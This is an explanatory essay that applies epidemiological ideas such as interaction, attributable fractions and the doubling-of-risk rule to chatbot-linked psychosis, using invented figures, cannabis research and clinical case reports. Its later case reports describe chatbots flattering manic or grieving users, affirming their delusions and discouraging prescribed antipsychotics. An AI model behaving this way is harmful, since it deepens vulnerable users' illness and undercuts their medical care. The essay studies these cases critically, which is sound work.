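With the invented figures this is 0.0001 + 0.0099 × 0.02 = 0.000298, or 298 cases per million users. The first part accounts for 100 of these cases and the interaction for 198. So about 66% of the effect of affirming replies would vanish if nobody were susceptible. (The interaction comes to 198 cases, not 200, because affirming replies would still cause 2 extra cases among those 20,000 people if they had only the ordinary risk.)

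It would be wrong to deduct that 66% from the harm the developer has to answer for, because careful replies would have prevented the same 198 cases. The formula also works with the factors exchanged. If *e* is the share of users who receive affirming replies, susceptibility raises a user's risk by

(R₁₀ − R₀₀) + (R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀) × *e*

When all users receive affirming replies, the effect of susceptibility is 0.0099 + 0.0099, and half of it depends on the chatbot's replies. That share falls to a third when half of the users receive affirming replies, and to zero when none do. The danger of being susceptible therefore depends partly on which version of the chatbot the developer releases.

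All 596 cases under the affirming version fit into one account:

- 100 would occur if nobody were susceptible and all replies were careful.
- Susceptibility alone adds 198.
- Affirming replies alone add 100.
- The interaction adds another 198, which count towards the effects of both factors.

A developer could use such a division to understate the effect of affirming replies. For a susceptible user, the two factors together add 0.0199 to the yearly risk, and affirming replies alone account for only 0.0001 of this, or 0.5%. But careful replies would also remove the interaction, which accounts for about half of the added risk. The benefit of careful replies is therefore the difference between a susceptible user's risk with affirming replies and the same user's risk without them.

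A predisposition can add almost no risk by itself. VanderWeele and Knol describe a study of smoking and a genetic variant linked to lung cancer. Of the added risk for smokers with the variant, 51.4% was due to smoking alone, 47.8% to the interaction and only 0.8% to the variant alone. The variant raises smokers' risk considerably, but it would be odd to call a smoker's cancer genetic and say that cigarettes only made it worse.

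The 66% figure assumes that susceptibility helps cause episodes, rather than merely accompanying something else that does. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour because that colour is associated with a relevant gene. Dyeing a patient's hair would not make the drug work better. Likewise, if a psychiatric diagnosis only identified users who slept badly, treating the illness without improving their sleep might not protect them. A developer could still use the diagnosis to decide whom to protect, because it would identify the users whom affirmation harms most. But anyone who argues that better psychiatric care would have prevented the harm needs to establish whether the illness itself contributes to episodes.

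### When susceptibility leads to more exposure

So far the example has assumed that susceptible users receive affirming replies no more often than other users. In practice they may use chatbots more, or raise delusional ideas more often, which gives the chatbot more opportunities to give such replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that the chatbot and the user influence each other in delusional conversations, although the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones. Other studies, such as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), use simulated users to vary vulnerability deliberately.

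Suppose that affirming replies reach 50% of the susceptible users in the invented example and 10% of the rest, or 108,000 people altogether. The replies cause about 110 extra cases a year. If they reached the same number of people at random, they would cause about 32. A developer that knew only how many users received affirming replies would badly underestimate the harm.

A simple comparison of users would instead overstate the effect of affirming replies. Users who received them would have almost 10 times the risk of those who did not, even though the replies only double each user's risk. The rest of the difference is due to confounding, because susceptibility makes both affirming replies and episodes more likely. Analyzing susceptible users and other users separately gives the correct relative risk of 2.

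The formula for the effect of affirming replies still holds, provided that researchers have dealt with confounding in this way. The effect of susceptibility, however, now has three parts, shown here with the yearly cases they add among the 20,000 susceptible users:

- the effect that susceptibility would have if all replies were careful (198 cases)
- the interaction, multiplied by the share of *susceptible* users who receive affirming replies (99 cases)
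- the ordinary harm of affirming replies, multiplied by the extra share of susceptible users who receive them because they are susceptible (about 1 case)

In the last part, susceptibility causes harm through the chatbot. A developer may be right that the illness led the user to the chatbot, but the replies still help cause the harm, and the developer can change them. The replies come before the episode, so this is not reverse causation.

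Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues looked for the same pattern with cannabis. In one of their two samples, genetic risk for schizophrenia did not predict how much cannabis people used. In the other, among people without psychosis, it slightly raised the odds of daily use, but most of that link disappeared after adjusting for genetic risk for problem cannabis use. To do the same for chatbots, researchers would have to know who was susceptible before they began using one.

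### Interaction and shared mechanisms

Rothman and Greenland define two factors as interacting when they belong to the same sufficient cause, as the old head injury and the icy path did in the broken hip example. This definition describes how harm comes about in a particular person. Additive and multiplicative interaction compare the risks of groups, and relating those comparisons to what happens in a particular person requires further assumptions.

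If some people would have the outcome with both factors but not with only one of them, epidemiologists say there is a sufficient cause interaction. Because different sets of sufficient causes can fit the same facts, *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) defines the interaction as present when every set that fits has at least one sufficient cause containing both factors.

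A large additive interaction can prove that some people have an episode only when both factors are present. In the invented example, 2% of susceptible users who receive affirming replies have an episode within a year. Of the whole group, 1% would have had one with susceptibility alone, and 0.02% with affirming replies alone. Even if no user belongs to both categories, at least 0.98% needed both factors, or 196 of the 400 cases among susceptible users.

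This reasoning requires that confounding has not distorted the effect of either factor. If it has not, VanderWeele and Knol explain, a RERI above 1 is enough to show that some people needed both. A RERI above 0 is enough if neither factor ever protects anybody from the outcome. That assumption is safe for smoking and lung cancer, but less so for chatbots, since an affirming reply might conceivably calm a frightened user who would otherwise have got worse. Data cannot confirm it, so it has to rest on knowledge of the subject. Without the assumption, a RERI above 2 shows that some people would have the outcome with both factors but not with just one or neither.

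Research on childhood abuse has used these thresholds. *Schizophrenia Polygenic Risk and Experiences of Childhood Adversity* reviews a study in which Guloksuz and colleagues compared 1,699 people with schizophrenia or related disorders with 1,542 others. The RERI was 7.61 for genetic risk combined with sexual abuse and 5.52 for genetic risk combined with emotional abuse. Both confidence intervals lay entirely above 2, and they concluded that some people would develop schizophrenia only if they had both the genetic risk and the abuse. For bullying, the RERI was 2.76, but the lower bound of the interval was 0.29, so the same conclusion would require assuming that neither factor ever protects anyone. Two smaller studies found no interaction. The conclusion also depends on there being no confounding, which is hard to ensure when parents provide both a child's genes and the child's home.

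Even when some people are harmed only if both factors are present, the factors may not act on each other. VanderWeele and Knol make this point with a disease that develops in two independent stages, and a similar model fits the chatbot example. In this model, an odd belief must first form and then harden into conviction. Susceptibility raises the yearly chance that a belief forms from 0.1% to 10%, and affirming replies raise the chance that it hardens from 10% to 20%. Multiplying the chances of the two stages gives the four risks in the invented example. Affirming replies then have the same effect on everyone with an odd belief, and susceptible users are harmed more often only because more of them have formed one.

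The same four risks would also arise if affirmation worked differently on susceptible people, for instance if illness made them less able to doubt a belief once somebody had agreed with it. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. A developer choosing a remedy would still want to know which explanation is right. If affirmation hardens anybody's odd beliefs, the chatbot can respond carefully to the belief without knowing who is ill. If susceptible people react to affirmation differently, replies that are harmless to most users may be unsafe for them, and the developer would have to test replies with susceptible people in mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the formation of odd beliefs separately from their hardening.

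## Attributable fractions and harm that comes sooner

Arguments about chatbots and mental illness often turn into arguments about percentages. A family asks how much of the harm was due to the chatbot's replies, and a developer may answer that most of it was due to the illness. Epidemiologists have a measure that seems made for this dispute, the attributable fraction. Among people with an exposure, it is the share of their risk that the exposure added:

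attributable fraction among the exposed = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In the invented example of a million users, affirming replies double everybody's risk, so the attributable fraction is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50%. There are 596 cases a year with affirming replies, and there would have been 298 with careful ones.

When only some people are exposed, the attributable fraction for the whole population is smaller. It equals the fraction among the exposed multiplied by the share of all cases that occur in exposed people. If a random half of users received affirming replies, there would be 298 cases among them and 149 among the rest. Two-thirds of the 447 cases would be in exposed people, so giving everyone careful replies would prevent 33% of cases (two-thirds of 50%). The population fraction rises as exposure becomes more common, even if the relative risk stays the same.

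### Why the shares can exceed 100%

The same calculation works for susceptibility. If all replies were affirming but nobody was susceptible, the million users would have 200 cases a year instead of 596. So 66% of the cases are attributable to susceptibility and 50% to affirming replies, which makes 116%. (By coincidence, 66% is also the share of the effect of affirming replies that depends on susceptibility. The two figures match only because affirming replies double every user's risk.)

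As with smoking and alcohol, the shares overlap, because 198 of the cases required both factors. Removing both factors would prevent 496 cases, or 83%.

The percentages of a harm attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit, because the same case can have more than one cause. A developer therefore can't argue that because 80% of a harm is due to predisposition, at most 20% can be due to the chatbot. Rothman and Greenland describe a well-known instance of this fallacy. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but this subtraction could not show it, because the same cancer can be due to both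 smoking and a person's job.

Subtracting the share of cases attributable to susceptibility can greatly understate the chatbot's contribution. In the invented example, with affirming replies, susceptible users have 100 times the risk of other users, so 99% of their 400 cases are attributable to susceptibility. Subtraction would attribute only the remaining 1%, or four cases, to the chatbot, even though careful replies would prevent 200.

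Subtracting the illness's share of cases leaves the share caused by the AI's replies only if no case needed both causes. A developer that does this therefore assumes that the illness and the replies never act together, which is usually the point in dispute.

People also misread attributable fractions as showing how much of a disease is unexplained. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some have taken an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major risk factors for breast cancer to mean that the other 75% of the disease has no known cause. But the cases in the 25% may also have unknown causes, and finding those causes could prevent some of the same cancers.

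### Why heritability does not rescue the argument

A developer might take its 80% from a heritability estimate. *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* (Dahlqwist, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) warns that people sometimes misread heritability as an attributable fraction. The paper uses a standard model in which each person's liability to a disease is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and the person falls ill if the total exceeds a threshold. Heritability concerns only the variation in this liability, whereas an attributable fraction is the share of cases that some change would prevent, so it depends on what the change is and who receives it.

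Dahlqwist and colleagues use a heritability of 36% for heart attacks in two calculations. They estimate that a treatment that lowered genetic risk by one standard deviation would prevent 4.5% of cases if doctors gave it to the 1% of people at highest genetic risk, and 17.9% if they gave it to the top 5%.

The model also shows that changes in environment can prevent many cases of a highly heritable disorder. Suppose a hypothetical disorder affects 1% of people and has a heritability of 80%. If everyone's environment became safer by one standard deviation, the average person's environment would be safer than 84% of people's are now. In this model, about 72% of cases would disappear, although environment accounts for only 20% of the variation. This is because most people who fall ill are only just over the threshold, so a modest reduction in risk would keep them below it. A heritability estimate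 doesn't show how much a chatbot's replies add to anyone's environmental risk.

### Unaffected, accelerated and excess cases

An attributable fraction of 50% sounds as if the exposure played a part in half of the cases. It may have played a part in more. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish three types of case among exposed people over a fixed period:

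- An unaffected case would have occurred at the same time without the exposure.
- An accelerated case would have occurred within the period anyway, but later.
- An excess case would not have occurred within the period at all.

The excess fraction is the share of cases that are excess. The etiologic fraction also includes accelerated cases, so it covers every case to which the exposure contributed. Most published attributable fractions estimate the excess fraction.

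Greenland and Robins illustrate the difference with a hypothetical group of military personnel exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Of these, 24 develop leukaemia over the next 20 years, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so six cases are excess and the excess fraction is 25%. The radiation could have produced these figures in very different ways.

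The radiation might have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, the six people who fell ill in the last five years would have fallen ill after the 20 years ended, so they are excess cases. The other 18 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but only after five more healthy years. In that case, the radiation harmed all 24 people, and the etiologic fraction is 100%.

Alternatively, the radiation might have given six people leukaemia by causing mutations, and had no effect on anyone else. In that case the etiologic fraction is 25%, the same as the excess fraction. With a perfect comparison group, we would know that 18 cases were expected, but not whether the radiation had made those 18 happen sooner. A larger study wouldn't help either. We could choose between the two accounts only if we knew how radiation leads to leukaemia.

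The susceptible users in the invented example raise the same problem. They have 400 cases a year with affirming replies and would have had 200 with careful ones, so 200 cases are excess. Of the other 200, the replies may have brought forward none, all or any number in between. The etiologic fraction therefore lies between 50% and 100%. This assumes that affirming replies never prevent an episode. If they do prevent some, more than 200 of the 400 cases would not have happened with careful replies, so 50% is still a minimum. VanderWeele (2010), in *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions*, likewise finds that researchers can give only lower bounds for the share of disease due to a particular sufficient cause.

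A developer that knew its excess fraction was 50% could truthfully say that careful replies would have halved the number of cases that year, but not that the chatbot did not contribute to the other half.

These definitions concern only the timing of a case. If a man's episode would have begun on the same day without the chatbot but been much milder, he counts as unaffected. Greenland and Robins suggest treating each degree of severity as a separate event with its own date. The start of the man's episode would still be an unaffected case, but his admission to hospital might be an excess case.

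### How long to keep counting

The excess fraction also depends on when researchers stop counting cases. Greenland and Robins give the deliberately absurd example of rabies among Americans born in 1860. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone whose nervous system it reached, so its etiologic fraction for death among those people is 100%. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection even without rabies, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

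Something less absurd can happen with a psychiatric illness that many patients would eventually have developed. Here are two invented histories of the 20,000 susceptible users. In both, the chatbot affirms delusional ideas for one year and then replies carefully, and 200 users a year would have fallen ill without the affirmation. (For simplicity, nobody has more than one episode, and the number of people still at risk stays the same.)

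In one history, affirming replies affect only users who would have fallen ill within two years, and halve the time before each user's episode. All 400 episodes that would have occurred over those two years therefore happen in the first year. In the other history, affirming replies cause episodes in 200 users who would otherwise have stayed well for at least five years, and affect nobody else.

| Invented figures | Episodes brought forward | New episodes |
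|---|---|---|
| Cases in the first year | 400 | 400 |
| Excess fraction over one year | 50% | 50% |
| Etiologic fraction over one year | 100% | 50% |
| Cases over five years | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Excess fraction over five years | 0% | 17% |
| Healthy time lost over five years | 200 years | 900 years |

After one year, the excess fraction is the same in both histories. After five years, it is zero in the history where the chatbot only brought episodes forward, even though 400 people lost an average of six months of health. The etiologic fraction is higher in the history with less harm, because it counts a person who lost a week the same as one who lost a decade. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death, whether he would otherwise have died ten seconds later or lived another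 70 years.

Lost healthy time captures the harm in both histories and shows which is worse. Researchers can estimate it by comparing how long exposed and unexposed people stay well, which requires a good comparison group but no theory of how the exposure works. Greenland and Robins therefore recommend such measures when the timing of a disease matters.

They do not think lost time is always the best measure. If homelessness contributed to many deaths, that would be a social concern even if housing gave some of the people it saved only a little longer to live. The total time lost also doesn't show how many people the exposure harmed. The 200 years lost in the first history could be six months for each of 400 people, or a year for each of 200 people with the other 200 unaffected. The dates of the episodes would be the same in both cases.

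### The doubling-of-risk rule

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Some courts therefore require evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk, because the attributable fraction, (RR − 1) ÷ RR, exceeds 50% only when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, lists many of the rulings. In 1982 a federal court in California, in a case about the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome after swine flu vaccination, stated that a relative risk above 2 would meet a plaintiff's burden of proof. In 1995 a federal appeals court used the rule against families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects, and the Supreme Court of Texas adopted a similar requirement two years later. Other courts have refused to impose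 this requirement. In 2002 a federal court in Kansas rejected Pfizer's argument that an expert could not testify unless the antidepressant Zoloft more than doubled the risk of akathisia, a state of severe restlessness.

Supporters of the rule compare the plaintiff to a ball drawn at random from an urn, as *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* does. Suppose that 100 cases were expected and 150 occurred. Fifty are excess, but nobody can tell which. If the plaintiff is like a random draw from the 150, the chance that theirs is an excess case is one in three, so a court that requires a chance of more than 50% should find for the defendant. A susceptible user in the invented example would lose very narrowly, because the relative risk is exactly 2 and the chance is therefore exactly 50%.

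*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. The chance that the exposure caused a randomly chosen plaintiff's illness in this sense is the etiologic fraction. The calculation from relative risk gives the excess fraction, which is the wrong measure if the law also counts cases that the exposure only made happen sooner. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls confusing the two fractions one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and says the error has found its way into precedents and legislation.

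The error can be large. In the leukaemia example, the relative risk is 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, so all 24 people would lose their cases under the rule even if each had lost five years of health to the radiation. Greenland and Robins also imagine an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. If the death rate is constant over time, the exposure exactly doubles it, and the formula gives an attributable fraction of 50% even though everyone was harmed.

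Another difficulty is that a relative risk is an average. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in the manual that US federal judges use, accepts that the rule has a certain logic but lists several assumptions behind it, including that the exposure does not accelerate disease and that the plaintiff resembles the people studied. It quotes an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. If the 10% were users with bipolar disorder, applying the rule to the average would defeat the strongest claims.

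Tortini defends the rule against both objections. If a defendant only made an illness start sooner, the plaintiff has lost less and should receive less, so the defendant would normally be the one to raise acceleration. Modern studies also record when people fall ill, so they can detect acceleration. As for averages, plaintiffs often have no other evidence, and a claim to belong to an especially vulnerable group is "hand waving" unless somebody has measured that group's risk.

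The reply about vulnerable groups is fair, because a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who wants the court to use a higher relative risk should have evidence of one. The reply about acceleration is weaker. A plaintiff's having lost less time is a reason to award less money, but it doesn't show that the defendant caused no harm. The dates of illness can show how much healthy time a group lost, but they generally can't show how many people lost it, and calculating the probability requires that number.

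*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, takes a sensible middle position. If the relative risk is above 2 and nothing marks the plaintiff as unusual, causation is more likely than not. If it is below 2, the probability of causation may still be above 50%, because the calculation gives only a minimum. Epidemiology can't settle the question in that case, so courts need other evidence, which for a chatbot user might include dated messages and medical notes.

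A user's illness lowers the probability only to the extent that it would have led to the episode at the same time without the chatbot. *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* quotes the manual's 2025 edition, which makes a similar distinction about genes. Before treating a genetic variation as a competing cause, a court has to consider whether the variation acts independently of the exposure and whether it competes with the exposure in the plaintiff's own case. The blog post objects that the manual neglects people whose genes make them ill through the body's normal processes, without a harmful outside exposure. That warning is reasonable for chatbot cases too, because some susceptible users would have fallen ill whatever the chatbot said, although a diagnosis alone cannot show that a particular user was one of them.

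### Cannabis and psychosis: a real example

Psychiatrists have used attributable fractions to estimate how much psychosis is due to cannabis, which, like an affirming chatbot, seems to harm only a minority of users. Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues (2019), in *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence*, compared 901 patients in their first episode of psychosis with 1,237 people from the same areas, at ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil. They asked participants what type of cannabis they had used and how often, then used official data on THC, the drug's main psychoactive ingredient, to classify each type as high or low potency.

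The odds of a psychotic disorder were 3.2 times as high among daily cannabis users as among people who had never used cannabis, after adjustment for differences including age, education, employment, tobacco and other drug use. Among daily users of high-potency cannabis, they were 4.8 times as high. Daily users made up 29.5% of the patients. Multiplying that share by (3.2 − 1) ÷ 3.2 gives 20%, the study's estimate of the proportion of new cases attributable to daily use.

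The fraction ranged from 44% in Amsterdam to 1% in the Puy de Dôme in central France. Some of this variation may be chance, because several sites had few patients and the odds ratios did not differ significantly between them. But 51% of the Amsterdam patients had used cannabis daily, compared with 11% in the Puy de Dôme, and a cause cannot account for many cases where few people are exposed to it. The fraction for high-potency cannabis was 50% in Amsterdam, 30% in London and 12% overall. Adding the two Amsterdam fractions would count some cases twice, because many people used high-potency cannabis daily.

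Di Forti and colleagues state repeatedly that these fractions assume causality. They cite sceptics who doubt that cannabis use affects how common psychosis is in a population. People predisposed to psychosis may be more likely to use cannabis heavily (confounding), and people with early symptoms may use it to feel better (reverse causation). Before adjustment for education, employment and other drugs, the odds ratio for daily use was 6.2, so these differences between patients and controls accounted for much of the association. Unmeasured differences may account for more of it, since the study did not adjust for genetic risk. If the true ratio were 1.5, the fraction attributable to daily use would fall from 20% to about 10%.

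The study has some protection against bias. Recruitment materials did not mention cannabis, and all the patients were in their first episode, so years of illness had not shaped their habits or memories. Psychosis was also more common at the sites where more of the general population used cannabis daily (a correlation of 0.8). This fits a causal effect, although cities such as London and Bologna differ in many other ways.

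Later research has strengthened the causal case but has not settled the percentages. Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues found that genetic risk for schizophrenia had little link to cannabis use, so a shared genetic predisposition probably does not explain most of the association between cannabis and psychosis, though genetic scores capture only part of a person's predisposition. The 2026 review *Mental health consequences of contemporary cannabis use in Europe* describes this association as among the best documented in psychiatric epidemiology. It reports that a recent meta-analysis of adolescents also found a higher risk of psychosis among cannabis users, and that the risk varied with frequency of use, the strength of the cannabis and family history.

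Even if the whole association is causal, the fractions don't show what would have happened to the patients without cannabis. Di Forti and colleagues write that 20% of new cases could have been prevented if nobody had used cannabis daily. Some of those patients might never have become psychotic, while others might have had their first episode a few years later. Cannabis may also have made the illness start sooner in patients outside the 20%.

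## Case reports, user reports and chat logs

Unlike the cannabis study, which compared patients with people who had stayed well, much of the published evidence on chatbots describes only people who came to harm. It includes detailed reports on individual patients and collections of many users' own accounts or saved conversations.

### New-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old woman

In 2025 Pierre and colleagues published one of the first detailed clinical reports. Their patient, Ms. A, was a medical professional who understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

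She started using ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she told the chatbot more about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". In some replies it sensibly warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. In others it listed traces he had left online and claimed that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, the chatbot replied: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

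The hospital stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics and a sedative. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. It now ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic as before.

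Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped to form the first delusion and was not just its subject. That seems right, but by their account Ms. A raised the idea of a hidden AI brother herself, when she was already very short of sleep. The chatbot's replies may have turned an odd idea into a conviction, but we can't tell from the logs whether it would have become one anyway.

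The relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it first appears. Augustin and colleagues list the case as demonstrating relapse when the patient went back to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. But she had also restarted the stimulant and lost sleep, and Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. So causes other than affirming replies were probably enough to bring on the second episode. The same causes may have been enough the first time too, although one episode can leave a person more vulnerable to another.

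Pierre and colleagues also suggest that if chatbots merely reinforce or exacerbate delusions, their role may be "more coincidental than causal". But a chatbot that makes a delusion firmer or longer-lasting has a causal role.

### Mania after psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a liquid psilocybin preparation, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over roughly the next week he barely slept, talked fast, approached strangers and came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI. He also had long, emotionally intense conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

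He gave Shah and Morrin a transcript that begins after he took the drugs and ends while he was in the emergency department. The chatbot was sometimes cautious, advising him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, but most of its replies encouraged his grandiosity. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it replied that he was not crazy and "might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

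The doctors detained him under mental health law. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks. During a later stay at a private hospital he was still mildly manic and refused olanzapine again, but he recovered over the following weeks without it.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot is a more plausible cause of the patient's refusal of treatment in the emergency department, because he gave its advice as a reason. But the delay was probably short, since he took the medication once he was on the ward. He refused again after the care plan had restricted his chatbot use, so he might have refused the first time even without the advice.

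The patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is only weak evidence that a safer chatbot was available, because a single prompt doesn't reproduce a long conversation.

The possible component causes in the three episodes were:

| | Ms. A, first episode | Ms. A, relapse | Man in his thirties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric history | Depression, anxiety, ADHD; a tendency to "magical thinking" | The same, plus one psychotic episode | None known |
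| Drugs | Stimulant and antidepressant | Both restarted; antipsychotic stopped | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol |
| Sleep | Two nights lost | Little, because of air travel | About five hours in six nights |
| Loss and stress | Brother's death | Brother's death | Parent's death, work stress, gambling debts |
| Chatbot's replies | Affirming, with some warnings | Largely not encouraging | Affirming, with some warnings |

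### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

Torous, Flathers and Roux proposed a typology with four labels for the chatbot's part in each episode. In the drug-related case the chatbot was mainly an amplifier, because it affirmed beliefs that had probably begun with the drugs. It was also partly a co-author, because it suggested how to promote and brand the man's revelations, and partly an object, because he believed his brain was linked to AI. In Ms. A's relapse the chatbot was mainly an object.

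Whether the chatbot was a catalyst in Ms. A's first episode depends on the definition. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous uses the term for people with no history of psychotic illness, which fits Ms. A. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) defines a catalyst as something that precipitates symptoms in "previously healthy individuals". Ms. A had three psychiatric diagnoses, so under that definition the chatbot could at most have been an amplifier.

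A clinician can look up whether a patient was ill before, but the labels "catalyst" and "amplifier" also assume that the chatbot triggered or worsened something. Bergson and colleagues classed most of the 28 Vanderbilt cases as amplifiers, six as objects, three as catalysts and none as co-authors, and one patient fitted none of the labels. The raters agreed in 83% of cases, which suggests that they read the notes in much the same way, but not that the chatbots had the effects the labels imply.

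The type of record may explain the lack of co-authors, since a story that develops over hundreds of messages is unlikely to appear in a clinician's notes. Torous's example of a co-author relies on court records, which showed that a chatbot had encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen.

The typology is easiest to apply when the illness clearly came first. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. When he raised worries about the drug, the chatbot repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His clinicians switched him to a monthly injection, and his delusions weakened over about three months.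 Missed doses could explain why he had stayed ill, but by the time his delusions weakened he was also using the chatbot less and seeing more people. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also note that his lack of insight may have contributed to the earlier failure of treatment.

### How drug-safety reviewers grade a single case

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect that a drug caused a side effect. They ask whether the reaction came after the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again. A reaction that returns is especially persuasive evidence, but restarting a drug just to see whether a patient became psychotic again would be unethical.

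The Naranjo scale, a common scoring system, covers these points and others in ten questions. Scores run from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more counts as a "definite" drug reaction, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

Hariri (2026), in *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, applies the scale to a 27-year-old soldier. He became psychotic about three and a half months after starting treatment with several drugs, including the antibiotic cycloserine. Two days after he stopped taking cycloserine, his score on a symptom scale was 25, down from 52 at his first assessment. But he had also been taking olanzapine for more than three weeks, and his doctors had raised the dose only days earlier, so either the olanzapine or stopping cycloserine could explain the improvement.

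The case scored two points because the psychosis came after the drug, and one point each for earlier reports of the same reaction, improvement after stopping, and objective confirmation of the symptoms. It lost one point because other drugs the patient was taking might have caused the psychosis. The total was 4, or "possible". If Hariri had ruled out other causes, the total would have been 7, or "probable".

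The scale can be applied to Ms. A's first episode, although it was not designed for conversations. If the exposure is chatbot use, the case gets two points for timing, one for improvement after she stopped, two for the relapse after she resumed and one for objective confirmation, and loses one for other possible causes. The total is 5, or "probable". If the exposure is affirming replies, the relapse does not count as a recurrence on re-exposure, because those replies were largely absent then. The total is then 3, or "possible". The second score is more relevant to judging a developer's conduct, because a developer can control the affirming replies.

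The question about other causes fits the component-cause model well because it concerns only causes that could have produced the reaction *on their own*. Ms. A's history of depression should not count against the chatbot's involvement if that history could have led to psychosis only in combination with the chatbot's replies, but two nights without sleep in a susceptible person taking a stimulant should, because they might have been enough to cause psychosis without the chatbot.

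Chatbot cases have one advantage over drug cases. A rash doesn't show which drug caused it, but a delusion may contain a phrase or plan that first appeared in a chatbot's reply, and a transcript can show when it appeared. This is good evidence that the chatbot influenced a particular act, such as refusing olanzapine. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot started the illness, since someone who is becoming manic will probably have grandiose ideas even without a chatbot.

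Doctors can attribute some drug reactions without a causality score because the injury shows which drug caused it, for example when they find the drug deposited in damaged tissue. The nearest chatbot example may be a case of bromide poisoning included in the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026). A 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. The poisoning explains his psychosis, which leaves the question of what the chatbot told him. When a chatbot affirms a delusion, there is no comparable physical evidence of what caused the harm.

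### How the patient would have fared otherwise

Even a complete transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot's replies. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, sometimes for five hours a night. The replies falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She became manic, heard voices and went a week without sleep.

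She also had a family history of mood disorder and had been anxious, depressed and suicidal herself. Around the time of the episode she probably had a viral illness and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. The mania cleared over three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first fell ill, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

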